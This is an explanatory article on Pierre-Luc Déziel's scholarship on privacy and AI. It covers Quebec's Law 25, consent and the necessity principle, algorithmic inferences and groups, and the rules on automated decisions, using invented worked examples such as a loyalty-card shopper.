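# Pierre-Luc Déziel on AI, Privacy and Law Reform in Quebec

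## Pierre-Luc Déziel and the privacy laws he writes about

Pierre-Luc Déziel is a law professor at Université Laval in Quebec City and holds a research chair on health data. He writes, mostly in French, about how privacy law deals with large-scale data analysis and artificial intelligence. Legislators have rewritten much of that law during his career. In 2021 Quebec adopted the statute now known as Law 25, which changed the privacy rules for public bodies and businesses. In 2022 the federal government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which Parliament never adopted.

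Across his writings, Déziel asks what privacy law can still do for a person when data about many people yield conclusions about that one. Suppose a shop's analysts find, in the loyalty-card records of thousands of customers, that people who buy a certain mix of products often have diabetes. The shop can now label a new customer as probably diabetic without her knowledge, although she has told it nothing about her health. Much of privacy law applies at the moment when she hands over facts about herself, such as her name and email address. But the diabetes label is an inference, new information deduced from other data, and most of the evidence for it came from strangers. CIFAR's *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, lists two articles from 2018, one on actuarial tools that estimate an offender's risk of reoffending and one on individual control and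 "algorithmic groups", the sets of people whom a system sorts together by patterns in data. In a talk on research data, *Les modèles du contrôle et des biens communs*, Déziel (2019) compared a model of individual control with one that treats data as a common good, and argued that the two converge on the practical task of managing who gets access.

### Career and present posts

Before turning to law, Déziel earned a bachelor's degree in political science and economics at McGill University and a master's degree in political theory and history at Sciences Po in Paris. He also studied art and architecture for a time at the Pratt Institute in Brooklyn. In 2011 he joined the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), a public-law research centre at the Université de Montréal, and Karim Benyekhlef supervised his doctoral thesis on privacy in an age of biosecurity. The Canada Research Chair in Collaborative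 Culture in Health Law and Policy, where he was an associate researcher, gives 2014 as the year of his defence. *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives 2015 as the year he completed the thesis. Both could be right if the formalities ran into the new year. The 2014 date is safer to cite because it refers to a definite event.

Before Laval's law faculty hired him in August 2016, he was also the CRDP's scientific coordinator and a postdoctoral fellow at a chair in information technology law. CRDP (2024) lists him as a current researcher.

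Université Laval's *Bilan des activités* (2026) lists Déziel as a full professor and as holder of the Canada Research Chair on the protection and "valorisation" (roughly, putting to good use) of health data. Several online biographies still call him an associate professor, which is out of date. According to the *Bilan*, he also sits on the scientific committee of a university fund for privacy research and serves as its expert adviser, for which the fund pays his chair $15,000 a year. The university calls it the Meta fund, and it grew out of a settlement agreement of August 2024. In 2026 he also received a $15,000 grant from the fund to interview minors in the care of Quebec's youth protection service about their expectations of privacy. The fund's rules require committee members to withdraw where they have a conflict of interest. The project fits the overall aim of his research, which CIFAR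 describes as finding out what people expect when others use their information and letting those expectations inform the law.

His other posts are harder to date. *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a page on the site of Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), lists him as leader of the institute's research on ethics, confidentiality and social acceptability, but still gives his old title. CIFAR lists him as a member of a network on AI for medical imaging. According to the IAPP biography, he was co-lead for law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity at Obvia, a Quebec research network on the societal effects of AI and digital technology. An Obvia announcement now lists Sébastien Gambs, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Vincent Gautrais in that role, so his term seems to be over.

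Obvia also helped fund some of Déziel's joint reports. One of them, *La gouvernance des données dans le domaine de la santé* (McAdams-Roy, Després and Déziel, 2021), discusses the idea of a data trust for Quebec's health data. The positions in such reports belong to all the signatories, not to Déziel alone.

### Which law applies to whom

In *Contexte légal et éthique de la confidentialité et sécurité des données sensibles*, Déziel (2026) told hospital researchers that Canada has more than 25 statutes on personal information. They are divided by level of government and by sector. Broader guarantees underlie them, including section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, section 5 of Quebec's own charter, and articles 35 to 40 of Quebec's Civil Code.

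The main privacy statute for Quebec's public bodies dates from 1982. According to the legal-information service Éducaloi, people usually think of it as an access-to-information law because it lets citizens obtain documents that public bodies hold. It also protects the personal information in those documents. The annotated text in the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec's *Loi sur l'accès aux documents des organismes publics* (2023) shows that the law covers documents in any form, including those that a third party, such as a contractor, keeps for a public body.

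Quebec passed a privacy law for businesses in 1993, and it took effect in January 1994. No other Canadian jurisdiction had a private-sector privacy statute at the time, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The current text, LégisQuébec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), applies to anyone who collects, holds, uses or communicates information about other people while carrying on an enterprise. The act sets no minimum size for an enterprise, so it covers a corner shop with a loyalty card as well as a supermarket chain. It does not cover journalistic material or health information held by hospitals and other health bodies, for which Quebec has a separate statute.

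The federal private-sector law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA. Parliament adopted it in 2000, and it took full effect in 2004. Most Quebec businesses are exempt from it and follow the provincial act instead, because federal authorities have recognised Quebec's act as "substantially similar". A notice from the federal privacy commissioner, *Quebec's An Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information*, sets out the limits of that exemption. PIPEDA still governs federally regulated businesses in Quebec, such as banks, and information that crosses the province's borders. Quebec law therefore governs the shop's card programme as long as the records stay in Quebec, and PIPEDA applies once the shop sends them to a marketing firm in Toronto.

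The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) is the regulator for the Quebec statutes. It can open an inquiry on its own initiative or after a complaint, even an anonymous one. It can also send inspectors into a business, order remedies and, since Law 25, impose financial penalties.

### The basic concepts, applied to a loyalty card

Personal information is information that concerns a natural person and allows that person to be identified, directly or indirectly. The name on a loyalty account identifies a customer directly, while a list of purchases filed under a card number does so indirectly, because the shop can look up the number. Under this definition, the shop's guess that a particular cardholder has diabetes is also personal information, since it concerns her and the shop knows who she is. The general pattern linking certain purchases to diabetes falls outside the definition because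 it does not concern any particular person.

Before the shop collects any information, it must decide what the information is for, and it may then collect only what that purpose requires. Lawyers call this the necessity principle. To credit points, the shop needs a way to recognise the account and a record of the amounts spent, but not the customer's marital status. It may not collect her marital status even if she consents, because the provision has no exception for consent. The shop also may not refuse to serve her for withholding it. If there is doubt about whether information is necessary, the act treats it as unnecessary.

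Consent applies only within those limits. The shop must tell the customer its purposes, its means of collection, and her rights to access and correct her information and to withdraw consent. If she then fills in the form, the act treats her as having consented to those purposes. The shop must ask for consent to each further purpose separately and in simple language, and a written request must be separate from other paperwork. Consent must be clear, free and informed, and it lasts only as long as the purpose does. Consent to any new use of sensitive information, such as medical or biometric data, must be express. Déziel's 2026 slides likewise present consent as one of the tools people use to control how information about them circulates. The next section covers his doubts about how well it works.

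Secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one for which the organisation collected it. The starting rule is that the shop needs fresh consent, but the private-sector act has five exceptions, and they matter a good deal for data analysis:

- The shop may use the records for a purpose consistent with the original one, which means one with a direct and relevant connection to it. Marketing can never qualify.
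- It may use them where this clearly benefits the customer.
- It may use them where necessary to prevent fraud or improve security, for example to spot stolen points.
- It may use them where necessary to deliver something the customer has requested.
- It may use them where necessary for study, research or statistics, provided that it first de-identifies them.

The last exception would let the shop look for its diabetes pattern without asking anyone, if it could show that it needed the records for the study. It would need consent from the people who fit the pattern to send them coupons for sugar-free products, because that is marketing.

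Information is de-identified when it no longer identifies the person directly. If the shop deletes names and email addresses but keeps card numbers, postal codes and purchases, it has de-identified its records, but someone with a little outside knowledge might still work out who bought what. The records therefore remain personal information, and the shop must take reasonable measures against re-identification. Anonymization must be irreversible, and nobody should be able to identify the person afterwards, even indirectly. Monthly totals of flour sold per branch would probably qualify. The distinction matters most once the shop has achieved its purpose, say after a customer closes her account. It must then destroy her information or anonymize it for some serious and legitimate use, and de-identifying it is not enough. It is an offence to try to identify a person from anonymized data, or from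 de-identified data without permission from the organisation that holds them.

### Law 25

Law 25 is named after its chapter number in the laws of 2021 and was called Bill 64 until its adoption. It amended the public-sector and private-sector acts, which now contain its rules. Several of the rules just described, including the definition of de-identified information, come from Law 25.

Pressure for reform had built for a decade. Mondaq's *The beginning of a new era for the private sector* traces the bill to calls from businesses, consumers and experts, and to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and made Canadian private-sector laws look dated. A Quebec government release on the newswire CNW, *Loi 25 sur la protection des renseignements personnels des citoyens du Québec*, cited a series of data leaks in the province. Ottawa had also tabled a privacy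 bill, but Quebec finished first. In *Quebec*, Henri and Deneault-Rouillard described the province as the first to complete a major reform.

The legislature gave organisations three years to adapt. The dates below come from two CAI notices, *Loi 25* (2022) and *Loi 25* (2023), except those for penalties and portability, which come from the law firm Greenberg Traurig's checklist, *Quebec's Law 25*.

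| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2021 | Bill 64 receives assent |
| 22 September 2022 | A person in charge of personal information in every enterprise; register and notification of confidentiality incidents; advance disclosure of biometric identity checks to the CAI |
| 22 September 2023 | Privacy impact assessments; new rules on consent, transparency and default settings; de-indexing (the "right to be forgotten"); penalties |
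| 22 September 2024 | Right to data portability |

A privacy impact assessment is an organisation's study of a project's effects on privacy. A business must carry one out whenever it acquires, develops or overhauls an information system that handles personal information, and before it sends such information outside Quebec. The assessment should be proportionate to the sensitivity, quantity and purpose of the data. If the shop bought software to analyse its card records, it would have to involve its person in charge of personal information from the start. The provision does not require the shop to publish the assessment or file it with the CAI.

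The amended act defines profiling as collecting and using personal information to assess a person's characteristics, such as health, economic situation, preferences or behaviour. The diabetes label fits that definition closely. A business that collects information with technology capable of profiling must first tell the person and explain how to activate the function. This wording suggests that the function should be off until the person turns it on. Law 25 also gave people rights to notice and an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them exclusively by automated means.

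Under the new disclosure duty for biometrics, a shop that wanted to recognise cardholders by their faces would have to tell the CAI before it began. Déziel's own comments on facial recognition have concerned a gap in the rules for police. He told ULaval Nouvelles that officers generally need a specific warrant to search a home or tap a telephone, but that no specific warrant exists for facial recognition, even though it is intrusive.

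The CAI can impose an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover on a company, whichever is greater, and up to $50,000 on an individual. A company can avoid the penalty by giving the CAI an undertaking to fix the problem, if the CAI accepts it and the company honours it. Companies can also face separate penal prosecution, with fines that start at $15,000 and can reach $25 million or more. The lists of failures that can lead to a penalty or prosecution don't specifically mention a missing impact assessment or a missing profiling notice. To punish either one, the authorities would have to treat it as collecting or using information in contravention of the law, a phrase that is probably broad enough to cover both.

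The private-sector act requires the CAI to report every five years on how the act is working, and the latest report was due in June 2026. The CAI announced 74 recommendations across all its fields of work in *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), a summary published that May. The summary's first topics under personal information are individual control, the necessity criterion and algorithmic inferences. Within a year of the report's tabling, a National Assembly committee must consider whether to amend the act again.

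## Consent and individual control over personal data

Déziel has written about individual control, one of the topics in the CAI's 2026 recommendations, since at least 2018. Individual control is the theory that people keep their privacy when each of them decides who may collect, use and share information about them. In 2018 he published an article in *Les Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle* on the limits of the right to privacy in the age of artificial intelligence. Its subtitle, as listed by CIFAR, refers to algorithmic groups, individual control and the cycle of information processing, which runs from collection through analysis to use. In 2022 he returned to individual control in a book chapter about section 8 of the Canadian Charter, which protects against unreasonable searches and seizures.

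In June 2019 he taught a class on why and how to protect "emerging" personal data. The reading list, in the Laboratoire de cyberjustice's *Pourquoi et comment protéger les données personnelles émergentes* (2019), includes the 2018 article. One required reading was a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel on predicting private traits from digital records. Students also had to read the introduction to *Group Privacy*, edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, and an article by Michael Birnhack on privacy and big medical data.

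### The case against relying on individual control

The article's title and these readings suggest roughly the following argument. The steps are a reconstruction, and the wording is not Déziel's.

1. Individual control assumes that information about a person comes from her, or at least passes through a point where she can refuse.
2. It also assumes that when she agrees, she can foresee more or less what others will learn.
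3. By comparing ordinary records of her behaviour with other people's records, analysts can deduce facts that she never disclosed.
4. Keeping those facts to herself therefore does not keep them private, and her consent to share the ordinary records does not mean that she accepts the deductions.
5. Laws that rely on consent do most of their work at collection, whereas the deductions arise during analysis and affect her during use.
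6. Such laws can therefore leave her exposed even when every organisation has followed the rules on consent.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel provide evidence that this kind of deduction is possible. They used people's Facebook likes to predict traits such as sexual orientation and political views. Someone who likes a band's page has no particular reason to think she is disclosing either trait. These predictions are only probabilities, though, and can be wrong about any given person.

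The claim about collection is more open to dispute, at least in Quebec, because the private-sector act also restricts what a business may do with information it already holds. In his article, Birnhack favours a "process-based" approach to privacy, in which the law applies to each phase of data processing. On that approach, the failure of consent at a single moment is a reason to protect people at the later stages too.

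### A shopper classed through other people's data

To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 of the loyalty-card shop's customers agree to answer a health survey for a study, and 800 of them (8%) report that they have diabetes. The shop's analysts compare the answers with purchases. They find that 500 of the volunteers regularly buy sugar-free jam, rye crackers and a certain foot cream, and that 300 of those 500 (60%) have diabetes. Among the other 9,500 volunteers, 500 (about 5%) have it.

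Marie, who never saw the survey, has a loyalty card, and the shop keeps a list of what she buys so that she can return goods without a receipt. One month she buys the jam, the crackers and the foot cream. Although she has disclosed nothing about her health, the shop's software matches her purchases to the pattern and adds a note to her account that she is 60% likely to have diabetes.

Different rules apply at each stage.

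| Stage | What the shop does | Main rules in the private-sector act |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from volunteers | Asks about diabetes | Necessity; express consent, because health information is sensitive |
| Collection from Marie | Records her purchases for returns | Necessity; notice of the purpose |
| Analysis | Looks for the pattern | Consent, or the exception for studies and statistics if the shop de-identifies the records |
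| Use | Labels Marie and sends her coupons | Consent, because this is marketing; prior notice if the technology can profile her |

Quebec law therefore still protects Marie after the shop has her shopping list, and does so more than the general argument suggests. But she can enforce these rules only if she learns that the label exists, and most customers have no reason to suspect it.

Marie also could not have prevented the shop from finding the pattern, because her data played no part in it. Even a volunteer who did contribute has almost no influence alone. If one of the 300 diabetic buyers withdraws and the analysts rerun the study, the estimate falls from 60% to 59.9% (299 out of 499). Bringing it down to 50% would take 100 withdrawals from that group. A volunteer's control over her own record therefore doesn't let her control what the shop can infer about Marie.

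Marie would also find it hard to correct the label. She may well not have diabetes, since 200 of the 500 volunteers who fit the pattern do not. If the shop had written "diabetic", she could show that this was false, but the note gives a 60% probability, which is accurate for people who shop as she does. In 2020, Quebec's Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie proposed a right to modify an inference, opinion or judgment made by an automated system. This right would let Marie contest the conclusion without having to find an error in the data.

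### Groups that their members don't know about

The buyers of jam, crackers and foot cream form an algorithmic group. They have never met and do not think of themselves as a group, and the group may disappear when the shop updates its model. They are unlike a religious community or a trade union, whose members know what they have in common and can complain together.

Discrimination law may not help them either. According to a text from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, an analytical system can sort people into groups outside legally protected categories such as race, gender and disability, without exposing anyone's personal information. Sometimes the analysts do not know which groups the system has formed. For example, a shop's software might offer worse discounts to people who shop after ten at night, many of whom might be shift workers. Late shoppers are not a protected category,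 and they would not see the discounts that others received.

In his January 2023 interview with ULaval nouvelles, Déziel discussed a practice that raises a similar problem, the anonymized reading of facial features. He distinguished it from facial recognition because it does not identify a person, but he thought it also raised concerns. The article mentioned the controversy over a pilot project to analyse shoppers' behaviour by video at Place Ste-Foy, a shopping centre in Quebec City. Most of Quebec's privacy rules apply only to personal information, so they would not cover such a system if it really kept nothing that could identify anyone, even though the operator could still learn how to influence a certain type of shopper.

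Some researchers and policy advisers want the law to recognise privacy rights for groups and a separate category of inferred data. Another text from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy describes both proposals as signs of the limits of a framework built on individual rights. An inferred-data category would be easier to add to Quebec's statutes, because inferences such as the label on Marie's account already count as personal information and the legislature would only have to attach extra duties to them. Group rights would be difficult to exercise, because the members of an algorithmic group usually do not know that they belong to it. A regulator could act for them. The CAI can already open inquiries on its own initiative, but it would first have to find out that the group existed.

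### Necessity when nobody knows what to look for

The necessity principle looks like a promising answer to the weaknesses of consent because it does not rely on individual control. A customer's consent cannot justify a shop collecting data it does not need. European law has a close equivalent, usually called data minimisation. But the principle requires an organisation to know its purpose, and what data that purpose needs, before it collects anything. In exploratory data analysis, the organisation collects the data first and looks for uses afterwards.

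Suppose the shop sells 2,000 products and its analysts want to know which purchases are associated with diabetes. Before the study, they don't know that foot cream matters and shampoo does not. They learn from the study that three products are enough to make the prediction, but they needed the records of the other 1,997 to find this out.

The shop could try to avoid this problem by describing its purpose broadly, for instance as "understanding our customers better". Almost any fact about a customer would then be necessary, and the principle would no longer limit what the shop collects. If the shop describes a narrow purpose, such as crediting points, it cannot justify gathering 2,000 columns of data in case some prove useful. The act also resolves doubts against the business, so a broad description is risky.

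The exception for study, research and statistics partly solves the problem, because it may let the shop search purchase lists that it already had a good reason to keep. But the exception covers only the use of data and does not permit the shop to collect extra information in the hope of finding something. After the study, the shop could also limit its working model to the three products that matter. An exploratory project can comply with the principle in this way, but only if the shop starts from data it collected for another valid purpose.

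How much this helps depends on whether the necessity requirement still applies after collection. Some organisations told the CAI that it does not. In its *Document de rétroaction* (2023), a summary of comments on its draft consent guidelines, the CAI rejected that view and cited case law beginning with a 2003 Court of Québec decision about Laval's transit authority. On the CAI's reading, the shop must be able to show that it needs the information at every stage of the information's life cycle. Marie's label would have to pass that test even if someone argued that the shop had deduced the information rather than "collected" it. The CAI agreed that organisations needed clearer guidance on necessity but left it for another time.

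### The 2023 consultation on valid consent

The CAI wrote the draft guidelines to explain what makes consent valid after Law 25. It consulted on them from 16 May to 2 July 2023 and received about 570 comments from 50 people and organisations. Obvia was the only group of university experts among the 19 organisations that sent briefs by invitation. Déziel wrote its brief with three co-authors, including Karim Benyekhlef and Vincent Gautrais. The CAI summarised the comments without naming their sources, so readers cannot tell from the summary whether Obvia's brief led to any particular change.

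Most of the pressure came from businesses. Nine of the 13 private-sector organisations that assessed the draft in a questionnaire rated it negatively, compared with one of nine public bodies. The numbers are small, but the CAI noticed the same tendency in the longer briefs.

The final version, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI)'s *Lignes directrices 2023-1* (2023), appeared on 31 October and has eight criteria. Consent must be clear, free, informed, specific, granular, understandable, temporary and distinct. "Granular" means that the organisation asks about each purpose separately, and "distinct" means that it keeps a written request for consent separate from other information. Some respondents wanted the CAI to treat only the first four as true conditions. The CAI refused, because consent that fails any criterion has no effect under the statute. But it made clearer that the guidelines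 are not binding, and it separated legal duties from good practices more carefully.

The dispute over express and implied consent ended in a compromise. Express consent is an active statement or gesture, such as ticking a box, while implied consent is inferred from a person's conduct. The draft had given "priority" to express consent. Businesses objected that implied consent is just as valid when the information is not sensitive, and the CAI removed the phrase, though it still generally recommends express consent. Other respondents wanted the CAI to drop implied consent. It declined, reasoning that a rule requiring express consent for sensitive information leaves room for implied consent in other cases. It also kept three factors from a 2016 Supreme Court of Canada decision for deciding when implied consent is suitable: the sensitivity of the information, the person's reasonable expectations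 and the risk of harm. Reasonable expectations are close to the subject of Déziel's own research.

Businesses also asked to group related purposes into a single request. The CAI held that the statute does not allow this, but explained that an organisation need not repeat its whole presentation for every purpose. It accepted that requiring separate requests can conflict with the aim of avoiding consent fatigue, the tendency of people who face too many requests to stop reading them. However, it attributed this tension to the law itself and said that complaints should go to the legislature.

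The CAI held firmer on pressure tactics. It maintained that a business that repeatedly asks for consent can wear a person down until her agreement is no longer free, and added only that a reasonable interval between requests may be acceptable. It gave no guidance on "cookie walls", which make visitors accept advertising cookies before they can use a free site, because there was no case law yet.

The eight criteria for consent are worthwhile rules for dealings between one person and one organisation, but they do little about inferences from other people's data. Every volunteer in the shop's survey could give consent that meets all eight, and the shop could still estimate Marie's chance of having diabetes. The CAI came closest to addressing this problem when respondents suggested ways for a person to express a choice to many organisations at once. It replied that new arrangements such as data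 trusts, in which trustees manage data for many people, might reduce consent fatigue while preserving control, but it would not rule on their legality in the abstract.

### Privacy as a balance of power

In the January 2023 interview with ULaval nouvelles, before a round table for the CAI's fortieth anniversary, Déziel gave a different account of why privacy matters. He said that the more transparent people become to organisations, the more power those organisations gain over them. A company that knows what people eat, read, listen to and buy is better able to influence their behaviour, or even manipulate it. He connected this to democracy, which in his view rests on a fair sharing of power.

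This account fits the problem of inferences better than individual control does. Marie's shop gains power over her through what it has learned from 10,000 strangers, even if every one of them consented freely. The harm also grows with scale. The shop can learn very little about other people from one customer's shopping list, but with a million lists it can predict how most new customers will behave. If privacy is partly about the distribution of power, lawmakers have a reason to limit such accumulation even when no individual complains.

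However, the account is less precise as a guide to law. A doctor who knows a patient's history also has some power over her, and most patients want the doctor to have that power. A legislature would still need to decide which kinds of influence are unfair, and a short newspaper interview was not the place for Déziel to define them.

Déziel named indifference as the greatest danger to privacy. The worst outcome, he said, would be for citizens to conclude that it is too late or too difficult to protect privacy in a digital world. The limits of individual control that he studies are a reason to want better law, though they could also lead people to ask why they should bother with privacy settings if they cannot stop others from inferring things about them. Déziel plainly thinks the law can improve. In the same interview, he said Law 25 had given Quebec's legislation a second wind and praised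 it for taking account of profiling and biometric data. He also described the European regulation that inspired it as solid and muscular. Fatalism would matter most politically, because legislators have little reason to pass or enforce such laws if voters have given up.

### Consent or rules about use

In the same consultation, the consumer group Option consommateurs used its *Guidelines 2023-1 on consent validity criteria* (2023) to ask the CAI to recommend that companies obtain consent for any collection, use or disclosure whenever possible. It also supported express consent as the default. The CAI gave a good reason for this position, noting that a person has no right to object when an organisation relies on an exception to consent. Consent may be a weak form of control, but without it they may have no say at all. The CAI therefore kept its advice that organisations should favour consent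 where circumstances allow.

Sylvain Auclair, also at Université Laval, took the other side in *Penser la protection de la vie privée au-delà du paradigme du contrôle* (2023). He argued that current privacy legislation is founded on individual control, which does not adequately protect people from predictive analysis, and he supported regulating how organisations use information instead. Such a rule might forbid shops from inferring medical conditions for marketing, even if their customers had consented. It would protect Marie without requiring her to read a notice or guess what buying crackers reveals about her. This approach has some precedent, since the first national data protection laws in Europe did not mention consent as a ground for processing.

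Defenders of consent have two good replies. First, rules about use require a legislature or regulator to decide which uses are acceptable, and people disagree about that. One diabetic customer may be glad of the coupons while another finds them humiliating, and consent lets each of them choose. Second, rules about use leave a shop free to gather sensitive information. Even if the shop promises to use it well, a thief or a new owner may misuse it.

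The second reply is a reason to keep limits on collection, which the necessity principle provides without requiring consent. The first is harder to answer, but it is strongest where a choice affects mainly the person who makes it, as when a customer accepts coupons based on her own purchases. When a volunteer agrees to help train a model, her choice also affects people like Marie. For inferences drawn from many people's data, the case for regulating use is therefore the stronger one, with consent as an additional requirement for things that people can reasonably decide for themselves.

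Quebec's act already combines the two approaches to some extent, since it restricts marketing uses but allows them if the customer consents. Déziel did not say in the 2023 interview whether he would prohibit some uses outright. His 2019 argument that individual control and the common-good model converge in practice suggests he does not see the two approaches as mutually exclusive.

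## Automated decisions and privacy law as a way to regulate AI

Law 25 has rules for automated decisions, which are decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. These rules apply whether or not the person consented to the collection of the data. Section 65.2 of the public-sector act sets out the duties of public bodies, and section 12.1 of the private-sector act imposes almost identical duties on businesses. Both took effect in September 2023. Neither section mentions artificial intelligence, so they can apply to a spreadsheet formula as well as a neural network.

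### What the person can demand

*Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, a Gouvernement du Québec guidance sheet for public bodies, sets out the definition as four questions: whether the body makes a decision about a natural person; whether the decision will affect that person, as the refusal of a grant or a job would; whether it relies on personal information; and whether the processing runs without any human intervention that has a real effect. If any answer is no, section 65.2 does not apply.

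Suppose Amina applies to a ministry for a bursary, and a program refuses her because her file shows a family income of $62,000, above the $60,000 limit. Before running the program, the ministry had to carry out a privacy impact assessment and consult its internal committee on access and privacy. It also has to keep the information it uses accurate, complete and up to date. The government also recommends an algorithmic impact analysis, mainly to avoid bias, but the statute does not require one.

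Once the program has refused her, the ministry has four further duties:

1. **Notice.** It must tell Amina, at the latest when it announces the decision, that the decision was fully automated. According to the guidance sheet, it must also tell her at that point that she can submit observations, and to whom.
2. **Explanation.** If she asks, it must tell her which personal information the program used, and the reasons and main factors and parameters behind the refusal. Here it could simply give her the income figure and the limit.
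3. **Correction.** It must also tell her, on request, that she can have the information corrected. If the family really earned $52,000, this is the right she needs.
4. **Observations.** She can put her case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. This helps if the figure is accurate but out of step with her situation, for example because her father has just lost his job.

These rights work best when a decision applies a clear rule to a fact that can be checked. They are less useful when a program has learned to weigh 300 variables, because Amina may not be able to tell from a list of the main factors which of them, if different, would have changed the result. The section also does not require the employee to make a fresh decision.

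Marie, the shopper from the previous section, would get little from these rules. The note that she is 60% likely to have diabetes is an inference rather than a decision, and a coupon probably affects her too little for the rules to apply. Section 12.1 would help her if the shop's software used the note to refuse her store credit.

### How much human involvement is enough

The word "exclusively" determines who gets these rights. For example, an employer might receive 400 job applications, use software to reject 350, and have a recruiter read the other 50 and choose someone. For the 350 applicants the software rejected, the decision was fully automated because nobody looked at their CVs, even though the employer might say that a human made the hiring decision.

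The case is harder when a clerk approves every recommendation. Suppose a city's software recommends accepting or refusing each request for housing aid, and the clerk confirms 500 recommendations in a row after a few seconds on each. Under the government's interpretation, human intervention counts only if it has real repercussions, and these clicks have none, so section 65.2 should apply. The city could reply that the clerk had the authority to disagree, and that the government's interpretation is administrative guidance rather than a court ruling. A judge would probably want to know what the clerk saw besides the recommendation, how long each file took and how often the clerk disagreed. Even if the clerk had rejected five of the 500 recommendations, that would prove only that the clerk could disagree, not that the clerk had considered the other 495 files.

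If a caseworker reads the whole file, meets the family and treats the score as one consideration among several, section 65.2 does not apply to the decision, even if the score changed the outcome. The family can still use the ordinary right of access to see the personal information in their file, but the agency has no duty under that section to tell them that a score was used.

Organisations can therefore easily avoid the rule by adding an employee at the end of the process. The rule is also hard to enforce, because an organisation that wrongly believes a clerk's approval exempts it will not notify the applicant, who will then have no reason to complain.

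### Déziel's article on the risk of reoffending

Criminal justice has many decisions of the third kind, in which an official weighs a score. Déziel's 2018 article on actuarial tools that estimate the risk of reoffending appeared in volume 60 of *Archives de philosophie du droit* (pp. 253–269). The volume, titled *La justice prédictive*, has more than twenty contributions and deals largely with predicting what courts will decide, while the tools in Déziel's article predict what a person will do. The illustration and objections below show what is at stake with such tools and do not summarize his argument.

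An actuarial tool converts facts in a person's file into points. For example, researchers might follow 1,000 people for three years after their release and assign three points for more than two earlier convictions, two for a first arrest before the age of 18 and two for unemployment. If 80 of the 200 people with all seven points reoffend, and Paul later scores seven, the tool estimates his risk of reoffending at 40%. It calculates his score from his own personal information and bases the percentage on other people's histories.

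Privacy law can correct factual errors in Paul's file. If the file lists three earlier convictions and he has only one, a correction lowers his score to four points. But if he really is unemployed, he has nothing to correct, even if he thinks it unfair that unemployment counts against him. He also can't correct the pattern in the data. *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics*, an Obvia brief by Nantel, Poisson and colleagues (2026), describes how racial profiling by police can leave a group overrepresented in justice data. An automated service that uses these data may then target the group even more.

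The Supreme Court of Canada showed in *Ewert v. Canada*, also in 2018, that a duty of accuracy can extend somewhat further than Paul's case suggests. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the federal prison service used risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without establishing that the tools worked for that group. The majority held that the tools' results were information about him, and that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep such information accurate, but it found no breach of his Charter rights.

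Benyekhlef and Lefebvre (2022) raise a related objection to predictive policing in *Rapport du Canada sur l'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice*. They argue that the software processes quantifiable facts to suggest where or when a crime might happen or who might be involved, but that understanding why crimes happen takes human interpretation. Similarly, a parole board cannot learn from Paul's 40% score why he might reoffend. Defenders of actuarial tools can answer that officials' unaided judgments are also fallible, and harder to check. That is a good reason to test the tools against outcomes, but officials should still explain how they used a score. Section 65.2 would not require this explanation from a provincial parole board whose members weighed the score themselves.

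### The 2020 white paper and what reached Law 25

The CAI had proposed stronger rights before the legislature took up Bill 64. In February 2020 it asked industry, researchers and civil society to comment on 17 principles in its *Document de consultation Intelligence artificielle*. It preferred to amend the existing privacy statutes in ways that would apply to any technology, rather than create a separate regime for AI.

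Obvia answered with a white paper by researchers in law, computer engineering and health. IID's *A White Paper on the Challenges of Privacy* names Déziel, Richard Khoury and Philippe Després among the participants. Obvia's paper also incorporated comments from the Université de Montréal's Cyberjustice Laboratory. According to Justicia's *Rethinking the protection of personal information* (2020), it aimed to explain the legal and technical issues to a wide readership and propose a concerted, interdisciplinary approach for Quebec. Its positions are those of the group.

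The CAI published a summary of all the replies, *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021), which attributes comments only to "respondents". Some respondents thought the necessity principle was outdated or confusing. One suggestion was to ask instead whether an inference was reasonable, and to make the organisation justify how it had reached that inference. The CAI still wanted organisations to consider whether they needed to make the inference at all. Other respondents proposed lighter duties for low-risk systems, and the CAI replied that Bill 64 already reserved some duties for profiling and automated decisions.

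The CAI used the consultation to prepare its brief on the bill. Several of its principles have counterparts in the final law, though these are often weaker.

| The CAI's proposal in 2020 | Law 25 |
|---|---|
| Define profiling and switch it off by default | Defines profiling; organisations must explain how to activate it |
| Announce an automated decision when collecting the data | Notice can wait until the organisation announces the decision |
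| Explain the main factors, the information used and the system's logic | Explanation covers the information, reasons, main factors and parameters |
| Review by a human on demand | Observations to a person able to review the decision |
| Let people contest an inference without proving it wrong | Correction of the information used for the decision |
| Impact assessment that includes an algorithmic analysis | Privacy impact assessment only |
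| Dissuasive penalties | Penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

Quebec's legislators drew on the European regulation, which already had rules on profiling and automated decisions. The overlap therefore does not prove that the consultation, let alone the white paper, caused these changes.

### Déziel's view of Law 25, and the gap for police

Déziel welcomed the result. In a January 2023 interview with ULaval nouvelles, he spoke of a second wind for Quebec's legislation, called the European regulation the international model, and noted that countries in Asia and Africa were adopting similar laws. The newspaper reported that he thought Quebec compared fairly well with other jurisdictions. Only the first measures of Law 25 had taken effect at the time, and the rules on automated decisions were still eight months away, so he was praising the law as written.

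Asked what remained to be done, Déziel gave the example of police using facial recognition, without a specific warrant, to identify someone in a crowd or a public place. The rules on automated decisions would not cover this unless officers followed every match blindly, because an officer who receives a match and then decides to stop someone has made a human decision.

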